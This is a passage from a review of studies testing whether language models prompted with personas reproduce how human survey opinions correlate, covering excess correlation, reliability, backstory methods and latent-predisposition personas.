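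It is also unclear whether the models linked unrelated subjects too strongly. In people's answers, the first component combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind. In GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, it consisted mostly of questions about consciousness and the mind, so some of the excess may come from links within a single topic.

In a larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and ratings of 21 values such as tradition and equal treatment. It did not mention party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as these personas, on subjects including trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

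Suchecki and Florès measured how tightly the answers went together with the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent dimensions they have. It is computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix, and for $J$ questions it depends only on the average squared correlation $\overline{r^2}$ between them:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

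The ratio is 15 if all 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all correlate perfectly. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios correspond to a typical correlation size of 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The models' correlations were almost twice as strong as people's, an excess similar to Qwen's on the American policy survey.

Random error in people's answers could account for much of this gap. Gemini ran at temperature zero, so its answers should hardly vary from one call to the next. If the survey's questions had a reliability of about 0.53, people's true correlations would typically be as large as Gemini's. To match GPT-5-mini, whose answers do vary between calls, the reliability would have to be about 0.45. Such values aren't unusual for single questions on political attitudes. Random error weakens correlations between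 questions and so raises the participation ratio, although Suchecki and Florès treat reliability as separate from the number of dimensions. The models may therefore fail because their answers lack this error, not because they misrepresent Europeans' opinions. Random error doesn't explain Qwen's excess on the American surveys.

### A few traits decide too much

The facts in a persona predict a simulated respondent's answers far better than they predict a real person's. In the European study, the 31 facts explained 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Random error in people's answers is not enough to explain this gap, because a typical question's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.22 to account for the difference from GPT-5-mini.

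Such predictability can make opinions correlate too strongly all by itself. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance that the persona explains on each of two questions, and let $c$ be the correlation between the average answers of different kinds of people. The persona then contributes

$$R^2 \times c$$

to the correlation between the two questions. If $c$ is 0.5, that comes to about 0.10 for people and 0.35 for Gemini. A model could therefore know the average answer of every kind of person and still link opinions too strongly, because it leaves out most of the ways in which individuals depart from that average. Among people, those departures can correlate too, which may be why the measured excess is smaller than this calculation suggests.

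Demographic traits in particular predict little of what a person thinks. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOPE, a set of personas based on two-hour questionnaires completed by 124 Americans. Demographic similarity explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in how similar people's answers were, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. Models given demographics-only personas often more than doubled this influence.

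GPT-4o exaggerated demographic differences by 101 percent with such personas, but by only 8 percent when they also included the person's own account of who they were. When the personas included all the available background, the differences were 6 percent too small. Venkit and colleagues measured the effect of demographics, not the correlations between questions, so a simulation could pass their test and still link opinions too strongly.

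A longer persona may instead tie a model's answers too closely to the traits in the persona. The nine circumstances explained about 6 percent of the variance in real Europeans' answers, and the 21 values explained about 7 percent. On the same scale, the circumstances explained 8 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, and the values explained 35 percent. In Gemini's answers, they explained 22 and 31 percent.

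The most influential fact in a persona made up about a third of what the persona explained, for people and models alike, so the models did not simply rely on one trait per question. But the influential facts differed: country mattered much more for people, while the models gave great weight to any value whose description resembled the question. For example, whether someone cares about nature accounted for 25 percent of the predictable variation in people's sense of responsibility for climate change, but 54 percent in Gemini's answers and 62 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Shi and Haupt's specialists in the philosophy of biology, with their biological view of identity, look like another case of this.

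A fact can link answers on different subjects only if it affects more than one of them. Some values affected answers on many subjects. The importance of "understanding different people", for example, was among the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers on 8 of the 15 questions, including ones on trust, immigration, income differences and climate change. If the same value shifts the answers to all of these, those answers will be correlated.

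To check that the model used these facts, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 personas. The variation that the persona explained fell by about half. The model then relied on a few of the remaining facts, but these made up for only 14 to 19 percent of what the removed ones had contributed. The original prompt listed the values last, directly before the question, and the researchers did not try another order, so a different layout might have made the models rely on different facts.

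### Typical members

A model may also answer as a typical member of the group would, rather than as a particular member. Much writing about Republicans or ancient philosophers describes what such people usually think. Training on such text could teach a model the group's usual view better than how much its members disagree. None of these studies examined training text, so the evidence for this cause is indirect.

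The main evidence comes from Suchecki and Florès, who compared each simulated answer with the estimated average answer of real people with the same profile and with the answer of the individual behind the persona. Gemini's answers correlated with the average at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. But the models' answers correlated with the individuals' answers at only 0.28 and 0.26, while a simple regression on the same 31 facts reached 0.44. The simulated respondents were thus closer to the typical person than real people are, but far from matching the true averages, which would have given a correlation of 1. Their answers seem to reflect the model's own version of what is typical.

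Asking a model again does not restore the missing differences between individuals. When GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for 1,000 personas, the variation between its answers was only 12 percent as large as the variation among real people that the persona does not explain. More random variation would not solve the problem, because a real person's unusual opinions mostly persist from one interview to the next, at least on issues where the person has a view.

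The simulated Europeans were also unusually interested in politics. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80 percent of them and GPT-5-mini for 89 percent, compared with about a third of the real respondents. A fifth of the real respondents said they were not at all interested, but only 0.1 percent of the simulated ones did. Opinions tend to be linked more strongly among people who follow politics closely, so the lack of uninterested respondents could alone make the links in a simulation too strong. None of these studies tested whether interest in politics has this effect in a simulation.

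Simulated people's opinions can be too strongly correlated even when they are no more alike than real people's. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on 6 of the 15 questions. On whether children should learn obedience, the variation due to the persona alone was 1.2 times the total variation among people. Where answers varied more, the simulated respondents disagreed more than real ones, but their disagreement followed their stated values too closely. Suchecki and Florès mention evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output less varied, but they do not claim that it caused their results. That effect would not easily explain the questions on which the answers varied too much.

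### One call or many

Putting the whole questionnaire into a single call, as Bang and colleagues did with GPT-6.1-Sol, may create some of the excess correlation. That model had by far the highest cross-domain correlations.

Qwen, Gemma and both models in the European study answered each question without seeing their other answers, and their opinions were still too strongly linked, so a shared call is not necessary for the excess. A shared call also doesn't seem to be the main reason for GPT-6.1-Sol's result. Consistency with earlier answers would strengthen the links among respondents of the same party, but party itself explained 7.56 times as much of the variance as it does among real people. The persona probably accounts for most of the excess. Separating the two influences would require giving one model the same personas with and without a shared call, which Bang and colleagues could not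 do with their mix of models.

Temperature matters too, because at zero a model always gives a persona's most likely answer, so personas with the same traits have almost no chance to disagree. Shi and Haupt used this setting for all their models, and Suchecki and Florès used it for Gemini. But GPT-5-mini ran at a temperature of 1, and its correlations were nearly as strong as Gemini's. Bang and colleagues also drew their open models' answers from the full range of probabilities.

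Larger and newer models have not clearly done better. Gemma linked opinions more strongly than Qwen on every survey, although the two are similar in size. GPT-5.1 matched the philosophers' correlations slightly less well than the older GPT-4o did. In Bang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6.1-Sol was further from people than the two much smaller open models were on every measure.

### Simulations that link opinions too weakly

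Other simulations link opinions too weakly. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho et al., 2026) reports that adding a persona barely changed the answers to most questions but greatly distorted a small number. Robbani's test on Mistral-7B likewise found that changing the demographic identity had little effect. If a researcher samples such a model's answer to each question separately, most of the answers will hardly correlate.

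The same model can make correlations too strong or too weak, depending on how the prompt describes the respondent. Bang and colleagues also tried Anthology, an existing method based on life stories. They had Qwen and Gemma write the life stories of randomly chosen American adults, matched each story to a real respondent with similar traits, and put only the story in the prompt. On the policy survey, with marginals matched to the whole sample, cross-domain correlations were 0.55 times the human level for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma, down from 1.54 and 2.43 with the usual list of traits. The stories did not state the respondent's party directly, which fits the idea that a few explicit traits cause the excess. But the comparison changes several things at once. A story may match its respondent only roughly, and the answers were much less consistent than people's, which also weakens correlations.

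Earlier tests gave more mixed results. GPT-3's associations were too weak or too strong depending on the temperature, and Cummins's simulated correlations were some higher and some lower than the human one. Neither test used several policy questions on unrelated subjects, where the excess correlation in recent tests is clearest.

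## Do models know which opinions go together?

Language models are fairly good at telling which opinions go together, even on unrelated subjects, but much worse at judging how strongly. Researchers test this by telling a model one of a person's opinions and asking it to predict another. A model that does this well can still be bad at simulating a whole group with the right correlations, so the excessive correlations in simulated groups don't show that models lack knowledge of how opinions are related.

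### Predicting one opinion from another

For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) first asked 376 American adults to rate their agreement with 64 statements adapted from OpinionQA on a five-point scale. Everyone rated every statement, and the correlations across the 2,016 pairs of statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change tended to agree that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58.

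Ma and Powell then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, only how a person had answered one statement and asked how that person would answer another. They used 20,160 prompts to cover all five answers to each of the 64 statements, with each of the other 63 as the target. For each pair, they correlated the answers in the prompts with GPT-4o's predictions, then compared these implied correlations with the human ones. The two sets correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.77 in the preprint, which counted each pair twice.

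Most of GPT-4o's implied correlations were near −1 or 1, far more extreme than the human correlations, which were roughly normally distributed. If the human correlations were also centred on zero, a model could score $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, by getting the direction of every correlation right and setting each one to 1 or −1, using no information about strength. GPT-4o probably got some directions wrong and made up for it by separating some strong links from weak ones. But its score is much better evidence that it can predict the directions than that it can predict the strengths.

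The method itself makes the implied correlations more extreme. Ma and Powell ran GPT-4o at a temperature near zero, so it nearly always gave its most likely answer. Suppose people's answers to two statements correlate at 0.3, and both sets of answers have an average of 3 and the same spread. People who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to one statement then average 2.4, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.6 on the other. A model that predicts these averages exactly and chooses the nearest option will answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Its answers correlate at 0.89 with the first answers, which it was given in the prompts, because they leave out the differences among people who gave the same first answer.

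However, temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ma and Powell also tried sampling GPT-4o's answers repeatedly and asking it for the probability of each option, but neither method made its answers much more varied or its estimates much better.

### Similar wording

People tend to answer questions with similar meanings similarly, so a model could predict many correlations only by comparing the questions. To check this, Ma and Powell used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar lists for similar meanings. They measured how alike two statements were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

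GPT-4o reproduced which opinions go together even when the questions were worded differently. Similarity in wording was weakly related to the strength of the model's implied correlations (r = 0.12). For pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20, agreement between the implied and human correlations was 0.77, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. The preprint's figure for dissimilar pairs was 0.72.

Ma and Powell nevertheless report that wording biased GPT-4o's estimates. They predicted the strength of each human correlation from the similarity of the two statements. When the human correlation was weaker than predicted, GPT-4o ranked it too high in 64 percent of cases. When it was stronger than predicted, GPT-4o ranked it too low in 72 percent. A bias towards wording would produce this pattern, but almost any imperfect ranking would produce a similar one. Pairs with unusually weak human correlations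 are near the bottom of the human ranking, so most errors move them up. Most errors likewise move unusually strong pairs down.

Wording may matter more in questionnaires about a single subject. According to the *semantic theory of survey response*, the meanings of the questions largely determine how people's answers correlate. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites work by Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues in which text similarity explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.

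Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested three recent models on two surveys, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles. They gave each model 20, 50 or 80 percent of a person's answers and asked for the rest. As a simple baseline, they filled each gap with the answer whose embedding was closest to that of an answer the person had already given.

All three models predicted people's answers better than the baseline in the car survey. In the other survey, they had no clear advantage when given only 20 percent of the answers, or about four per person. The baseline also reproduced the pattern of covariances in that survey at least as well as the models did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its better version scored 0.95 and the models scored 0.87 to 0.91. In the car survey, the baseline reached only 0.74, while the models scored 0.91 to 0.94.

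The models may have seen the car survey's data or similar results in training, because the data are public and many researchers have studied the subject. The data on light electric vehicles are not public. Two surveys are too few to show whether this explains the difference. Even so, a study that omits the wording baseline may credit a model with knowledge that it did not need.

### Predicting individual people

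In their third study, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o three or eight of a participant's real answers and asked it to predict the participant's answer to a target statement. They supplied answers either to the statements most similar in wording to the target, or to the statements that correlated most strongly with it among people, chosen from those with a similarity of at most 0.20.

They compared GPT-4o with random forests (combinations of many decision trees) trained on the human answers. The forests estimate how well anyone could predict the target from the same information. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for all 64 statements and for those on which the forests did better with dissimilar statements (24 with three known answers and 14 with eight).

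| Known answers | GPT-4o, all | Forests, all | GPT-4o, selected | Forests, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
| 8 similar | 45.2 | 49.6 | 40.8 | 45.1 |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 47.6 |

Chance was 29.4 percent, so GPT-4o achieved much of the possible improvement over chance even with dissimilar statements. On the selected targets, it too did better with dissimilar statements than with similar ones. Copying the answer to the most similar question could not have produced this result. But GPT-4o gained only 0.8 and 1.4 points, while the forests gained 3.4 and 2.5. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o still relies partly on wording. Some of the forests' larger gain may be luck, since the researchers selected these targets because the forests had done better on them.

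A larger study, *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025), compares how well models predict a person's opinions from their other opinions and from their background. It used votes from Debate.org, a website where people debated propositions and voted for or against them between 2007 and 2018. The researchers took 5,775 users with at least five recorded opinions, held back the latest 20 percent of each user's opinions, and asked nine small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) to predict them. The prompts included background facts about the user, the user's earlier opinions, both, or neither. The researchers removed earlier opinions that were nearly identical to a held-back one.

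The table gives the average macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to agreement and disagreement. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Subject | No information | Background | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

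Background facts and earlier opinions were about equally useful overall. Background helped most on religion and politics, and earlier opinions helped more on subjects such as sports. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 63.5 when given both. Adding more earlier opinions did not consistently help, and most models did worse with over 50.

The background facts that Malone and colleagues call demographics include the user's political and religious ideology. A user who gives their religion as agnostic has already said a good deal about whether they believe in God. The study therefore can't show that age, education or income alone would be as useful as earlier opinions.

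The models may know more about how opinions are related than these modest scores suggest, because weak correlations limit how accurate any prediction can be. If two yes-or-no opinions each split 50/50 and have a positive correlation $r$, the best possible prediction of one from the other is right with probability $(1+r)/2$. With a correlation of 0.2, that is only 60 percent. Malone and colleagues did not train a model on the votes to estimate the best achievable score, as Ma and Powell did, or ask people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how much better the models could have done.

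### Learning a map of beliefs

Researchers can also teach a model which opinions the same people hold. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) did this in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, using 197,306 Debate.org votes from 40,280 users. They started with S-BERT, a small language model that turns sentences into embeddings, and wrote each vote as a sentence such as "I agree with the following: abortion is morally justified."

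Each example used to train the model contained three beliefs: an anchor, a belief that people who held the anchor also held, and either the opposite of the anchor or a belief common among people who held that opposite. Training moved the anchor closer to the second belief and away from the third. As a result, beliefs that the same people often hold ended up near each other in a 768-dimensional space, even if their wording had little in common.

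Before training, S-BERT placed the anchor closer to the correct belief in only 38 percent of the test cases, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because sentences agreeing and disagreeing with the same proposition are almost identical. After training, it was right in 67 percent of the test cases and 95 percent of the training cases. The gap suggests that much of what it learned applied only to the beliefs in its training data.

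Lee and colleagues predicted a user's vote in a new debate by averaging the positions of the user's known beliefs and choosing the side of the debate closer to that average. This was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent before training and 53 percent for always choosing the more common side. Llama 2, an older Meta chatbot model with 13 billion parameters, was right 54 percent of the time when given examples of the user's beliefs. Religion was easier to predict than sports, as in the study by Malone and colleagues.

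A map of this kind covers thousands of propositions, far more than any survey could ask the same people about, and it can place new ones. But the distance between two beliefs is the same for everyone, so the map cannot represent both of the groups Baldassarri and Goldberg call ideologues and alternatives, who link views on abortion and taxes in opposite ways. The distances also don't directly give the correlations within a simulated group.

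### Describing a group and simulating it

Researchers can also ask a model for the correlation directly. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimate the correlations between 249 pairs of statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". They gave the same task to 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and related fields.

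Both models made smaller errors than the vast majority of the lay people and the academics. When the researchers took the median estimate for each pair, which cancels out many individual errors, the academics did better than the models on most measures. PersonalityMap, a specialised network trained on about 992,000 pairs of statements, also did better than the models on most measures, but two of the paper's authors created it. The statements are about personality, not politics, but the study shows that a general model can estimate how strongly two statements correlate reasonably well when it doesn't have to answer as a person.

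For single questions, models describe a group's answers more accurately than they simulate them. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models about groups such as Democrats, women and Black Americans, and about people from different countries. The models either stated the percentage of the group choosing each option or wrote 30 sample answers. For some models, the researchers also recorded the probabilities assigned to the option letters. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real group, so lower is better.

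| Model | Stated percentages | 30 sample answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Dividing the answers evenly among the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, would score 0.363, better than the option probabilities did. The errors in the sample answers are partly due to chance, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would score 0.115. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between sample answers and stated percentages. Anthropic's Opus scored 0.226 with stated percentages and 0.325 with sample answers, but adding unrelated random error of that size to its stated percentages would raise its score to only about 0.25.

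A simpler experiment shows the problem even when the model has all the information it needs. Meister and colleagues told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a toss. The model could state the probabilities in the prompt accurately, but the ones it assigned to heads and tails when simulating the toss were far from them. They suggest having the model state a group's percentages, then using a separate random number generator to draw simulated answers from those percentages.

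Meister and colleagues studied older models and single questions. Their idea could be extended by asking a model what share of a group gives each combination of answers to two questions, though they did not try this. The estimates for different pairs of questions would then have to be compatible. If opinions A and B correlate at 0.9 and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, so no group could match an estimate of 0.3 for A and C. The researcher would have to adjust such estimates before drawing any respondents. Small errors are most likely to make estimates incompatible when the correlations are close to −1 or 1, like those implied by GPT-4o's predictions.

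### The right order at the wrong strength

A model can rank every pair of questions correctly by how strongly they correlate and still make all the correlations too strong. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found nearly this in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality questions and had the models answer nine other psychological questionnaires as those people. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations between scales explained 92 percent of the variation in the simulated ones, but the slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.3 became roughly 0.43. The correlation between the human and simulated values would be about 0.96, because that measure ignores the excess.

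Every model in the study made the correlations too strong, and did so more than a baseline that used only the similarity of the questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models leave out the random error in people's answers. If that were the only cause and all the scales were equally reliable, a factor of 1.42 would imply a reliability of 0.70, which is plausible for scales that combine several questions. The factor was still 1.42 when Gemini answered each question in a separate call, so consistency with its own earlier answers did not cause the excess here.

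Another cause of exaggerated correlations is the instruction to predict what a person will say. Suppose two opinions each split 50/50 and correlate at 0.2. A model that is told a person's first opinion and always predicts the same side on the second is right 60 percent of the time, but the simulated group has a correlation of 1. A model that predicts the same side 60 percent of the time reproduces the correct correlation but is right about individuals only 52 percent of the time. Scoring models on individual accuracy therefore favours those that exaggerate the correlation.

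If a model makes every correlation too strong by the same factor, a researcher can correct the correlations by dividing them by that factor. But finding the factor requires human answers, and a factor from one study may not apply to another, since Bang and colleagues found that the excess varied widely across surveys and models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also reports that generative models produce excessive correlations.

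### A whole sample's structure

Most of these studies compare models with a whole sample, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict how opinion correlations differ between groups. Ma and Powell's human correlations combine 198 Democrats, 85 Republicans and 93 other people, and their prompts for GPT-4o named no group. A model could predict the direction of many correlations correctly using only which opinions belong to the left and which to the right. It could also assume the same 2,016 correlations for Democrats, Republicans and independents without lowering its score. Meister and colleagues named groups, but they asked about one question at a time. To test whether a model can predict a particular group's correlations, researchers would need to name the group in Ma and Powell's prompts and compare the predictions with correlations among its members alone.

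## Can better personas give simulated groups a realistic opinion structure?

Better personas can make the correlations in a simulated group more realistic, but so far none has matched people's correlations as closely as a second sample of people does. Some common remedies appear to work only because they make each simulated respondent answer more randomly, which weakens the correlations. Larger gains have come from giving simulated respondents stable opinions that their party and demographic traits don't predict. Researchers have drawn these opinions at random or taken them from interviews with real people.

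### How random answers can improve the score

Suppose a simulated respondent's answer has three independent parts: a general outlook that affects every subject, a view specific to the subject, and random variation that changes each time the model answers. The correlation between questions on different subjects is then the share of the variance due to the outlook. Questions on the same subject also have the specific view in common, so their correlation is the outlook's share plus the specific view's share. This sum is also the test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between two answers to the same question. The table shows two ways to halve a correlation of 0.4 between subjects.

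| Simulation | Outlook | Specific view | Random | Correlation between subjects | Correlation within a subject | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| More random answers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| More stable differences | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If real opinions on different subjects correlate at 0.2, both changes bring the simulated correlation to the right level. But adding randomness also halves the correlation within each subject and makes respondents often contradict themselves when asked again. People's answers contain random error too, so a researcher can justify adding some to a simulation that is more reliable than people. Once reliability is below the human level, more randomness may still improve the score but makes the respondents less realistic.

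With a model that reveals its answer probabilities, a researcher can calculate reliability without asking twice. If $x_{rj}$ is respondent $r$'s answer to question $j$, the reliability is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(E[x_{rj}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(E[x_{rj}]\big) + E_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(x_{rj})\big]}$$

Reliability is the variance between respondents' expected answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average random variance of a single respondent's answers. If half of the respondents have an 80 percent chance of supporting a policy and the rest have a 20 percent chance, the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. In the 14-question policy survey used by Bang and colleagues, real people's answers ten days apart correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified with a party, which is about twice as high. The human figure may slightly understate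 how consistent people are, because some may have changed their minds during the ten days.

### Temperature, instructions and life stories

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. Another is to tell the model that real people often hold mixed views and that it should not answer as a typical group member. Researchers also replace or supplement the list of traits with a *backstory*, a first-person account of the respondent's life.

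The best-known method of this kind is Anthology. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. They then had the model answer demographic questions several times as each narrator, to estimate the probabilities of the narrator's age, education and other traits. To score how well a narrator matched a real survey respondent, they multiplied the narrator's probabilities of having each of the respondent's traits. For example, a narrator who is a woman with probability 0.9 and a Democrat with probability 0.6 scores 0.54 as a match for a Democratic woman. Finally, they added the respondent's traits to the matched story and asked the model the survey questions.

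Moon and colleagues used *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They argue that assistant training suppresses much of the variety in human views and makes models write short, evasive life stories. On three Pew surveys, Anthology matched the distributions of people's answers up to 18 percent better than earlier methods and improved measures of consistency by up to 27 percent. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extended the method to longer stories, which a single question could not reliably produce. It generates them as interviews with several questions, and another model checks the answers.

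Bang and colleagues compared these remedies on Qwen after matching the distribution of answers within each party. In the table, "error" is the distance between the simulated and human correlation matrices, and reliability is a share of the human level. The last two columns show the results after the researchers *sharpened* the answer probabilities, making the most likely answer even more likely, so that the same simulated respondents were about as consistent as people.

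| Persona | Error | Reliability | Error, sharpened | Reliability, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of traits | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Traits, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | | |
| Diversity instruction | 1.52 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Traits as a first-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Life story written from the traits | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.59 | | |
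| Second sample of people | 1.10 | 1.00 | | |

Most of the remedies reduced the error a little, but they also made respondents less reliable, at 33 to 59 percent of the human level. When the researchers removed the extra randomness, the errors rose well above the original 1.65, so the personas had not corrected how opinions were linked.

Because of this randomness, repeating a survey of the simulated group would show about twice as much change of opinion as there really was. Over ten days, real people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases. With the remedies, the answers of Qwen's respondents did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent.

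Randomness doesn't explain the results for every model. Gemma was already about as reliable as people when given a list of traits. Raising the temperature lowered its reliability only to 90 percent of the human level, and its opinions on different subjects remained 1.92 times as strongly correlated as people's. Diversity instructions did somewhat better, with correlations 1.72 times as strong as people's at the same reliability. GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as reliable as people with every persona type tested on it.

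Before any adjustment of the distributions, the diversity instruction also made members of the same party more alike on every model and survey. This may be because every respondent gets the same general reminder that people differ, with no details about how that respondent differs from others.

Bang and colleagues tested a reduced version of Anthology. They had no base versions of their models, so assistant models wrote the stories. They also used 400 stories instead of about 10,000 and did not add the respondent's traits. Kang (2026), one of Anthology's developers, argues in the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* that many reported failures of simulation come from asking assistant models to play a role. A fair test of that claim would give a base model and its assistant version the same personas and compare their correlations at equal reliability.

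### Drawing a respondent with stable opinions

Bang and colleagues' own method, *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, gives each simulated respondent individual opinions that stay the same whenever the model answers. It adds randomly drawn characteristics to the usual list of traits, without using anyone's actual survey answers.

The method first assigns each simulated respondent a level of political engagement. It gives those who follow politics closely no departures from their party's views and those who rarely follow politics many, as Converse's and Zaller's work suggests. It then randomly rates six values (tradition, independent thinking, security, helping others, achievement and fairness) as "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to each respondent, with equal probability and regardless of party. This is meant to let opinions vary together for reasons other than party.

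For each subject in the survey, the researchers also draw a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number determines how far the respondent departs from people with the same general politics, but the thresholds depend on engagement. These are the resulting probabilities for each subject:

| Follows politics | Share of respondents | About the same | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
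|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very closely | 25% | no departures stated | | |
| Somewhat | 35% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Rarely | 40% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

Ruth is an invented respondent, a 52-year-old conservative and weak Republican who rarely follows politics. Tradition, security and helping others are very important to her, and achievement is not. Her draws for the five subjects are −0.9 for climate, 0.3 for bank regulation, 0.1 for infrastructure, −0.5 for veterans' care and 1.1 for taxes, where negative numbers mean more liberal. The thresholds for someone who rarely follows politics are 0.24 and 0.72, so the prompt describes Ruth, compared with people who share her politics, as noticeably more liberal on climate, somewhat more liberal on veterans' care, somewhat more conservative on bank regulation and noticeably more conservative on taxes. If she followed politics somewhat, the thresholds would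 be 0.64 and 1.92, and the same draws would make her only somewhat more liberal on climate and somewhat more conservative on taxes, with typical views on the rest.

The model then reads this description and a survey question. Suppose the question is about a climate policy, with three options, and the model gives Ruth a 25 percent chance of opposing it, 30 percent of being neutral and 45 percent of supporting it. Two separate draws would give the same answer only 36 percent of the time. Sharpening raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

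$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/\tau}}$$

With the researchers' setting of $\tau = 0.15$, Ruth's probabilities become 2, 6 and 92 percent, and two draws match 85 percent of the time.

The last step, *calibration*, corrects the answer distributions as described earlier, using published totals for each party. Suppose that after sharpening, 45 percent of simulated Republicans oppose the policy, 15 percent are neutral and 40 percent support it, while the published shares are 50, 20 and 30. Calibration starts at the bottom of the scale, changing a third of the neutral answers to opposition and then a quarter of the supporting answers to neutral. Ruth now has a 4 percent chance of opposing the policy, a 27 percent chance of being neutral and a 69 percent chance of supporting it. She is still much more likely to support it than the average Republican, but calibration has made her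 answers less consistent again, and two draws of her answer would now agree 55 percent of the time. The computer then draws her answer from these probabilities.

The method weakens correlations between subjects, as the stable differences in the first table do. Ruth's departure on climate is unrelated to her departure on taxes, so it weakens the correlation between the two subjects. But it affects all her climate answers and stays the same when she answers again.

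### What the stable differences improve

Bang and colleagues compared the persona types at the same reliability, 90 percent of the human level, so that extra randomness would not count as an improvement. Their method had the smallest correlation error on all three surveys with both open models. Errors are comparable only within a survey because the surveys have different numbers of questions.

| Survey and model | Their method | Best alternative | Second sample of people |
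|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The method closed between 18 and 66 percent of the gap between the best alternative and a second sample of people. Its lead was least certain on the spending survey with Gemma, where it had the smallest error in only 76 percent of the random half-samples. The lead also depends on requiring the methods to be equally reliable. When each method used the settings chosen for it, the new method was clearly better than every alternative only on the General Social Survey with Gemma. On the policy survey with Qwen, the new method had a higher error than life stories (1.68 versus 1.46) but was more than twice as reliable.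 Qwen's respondents changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the human rate of 8.1 percent, while Gemma's did so far too rarely, in only 0.4 percent.

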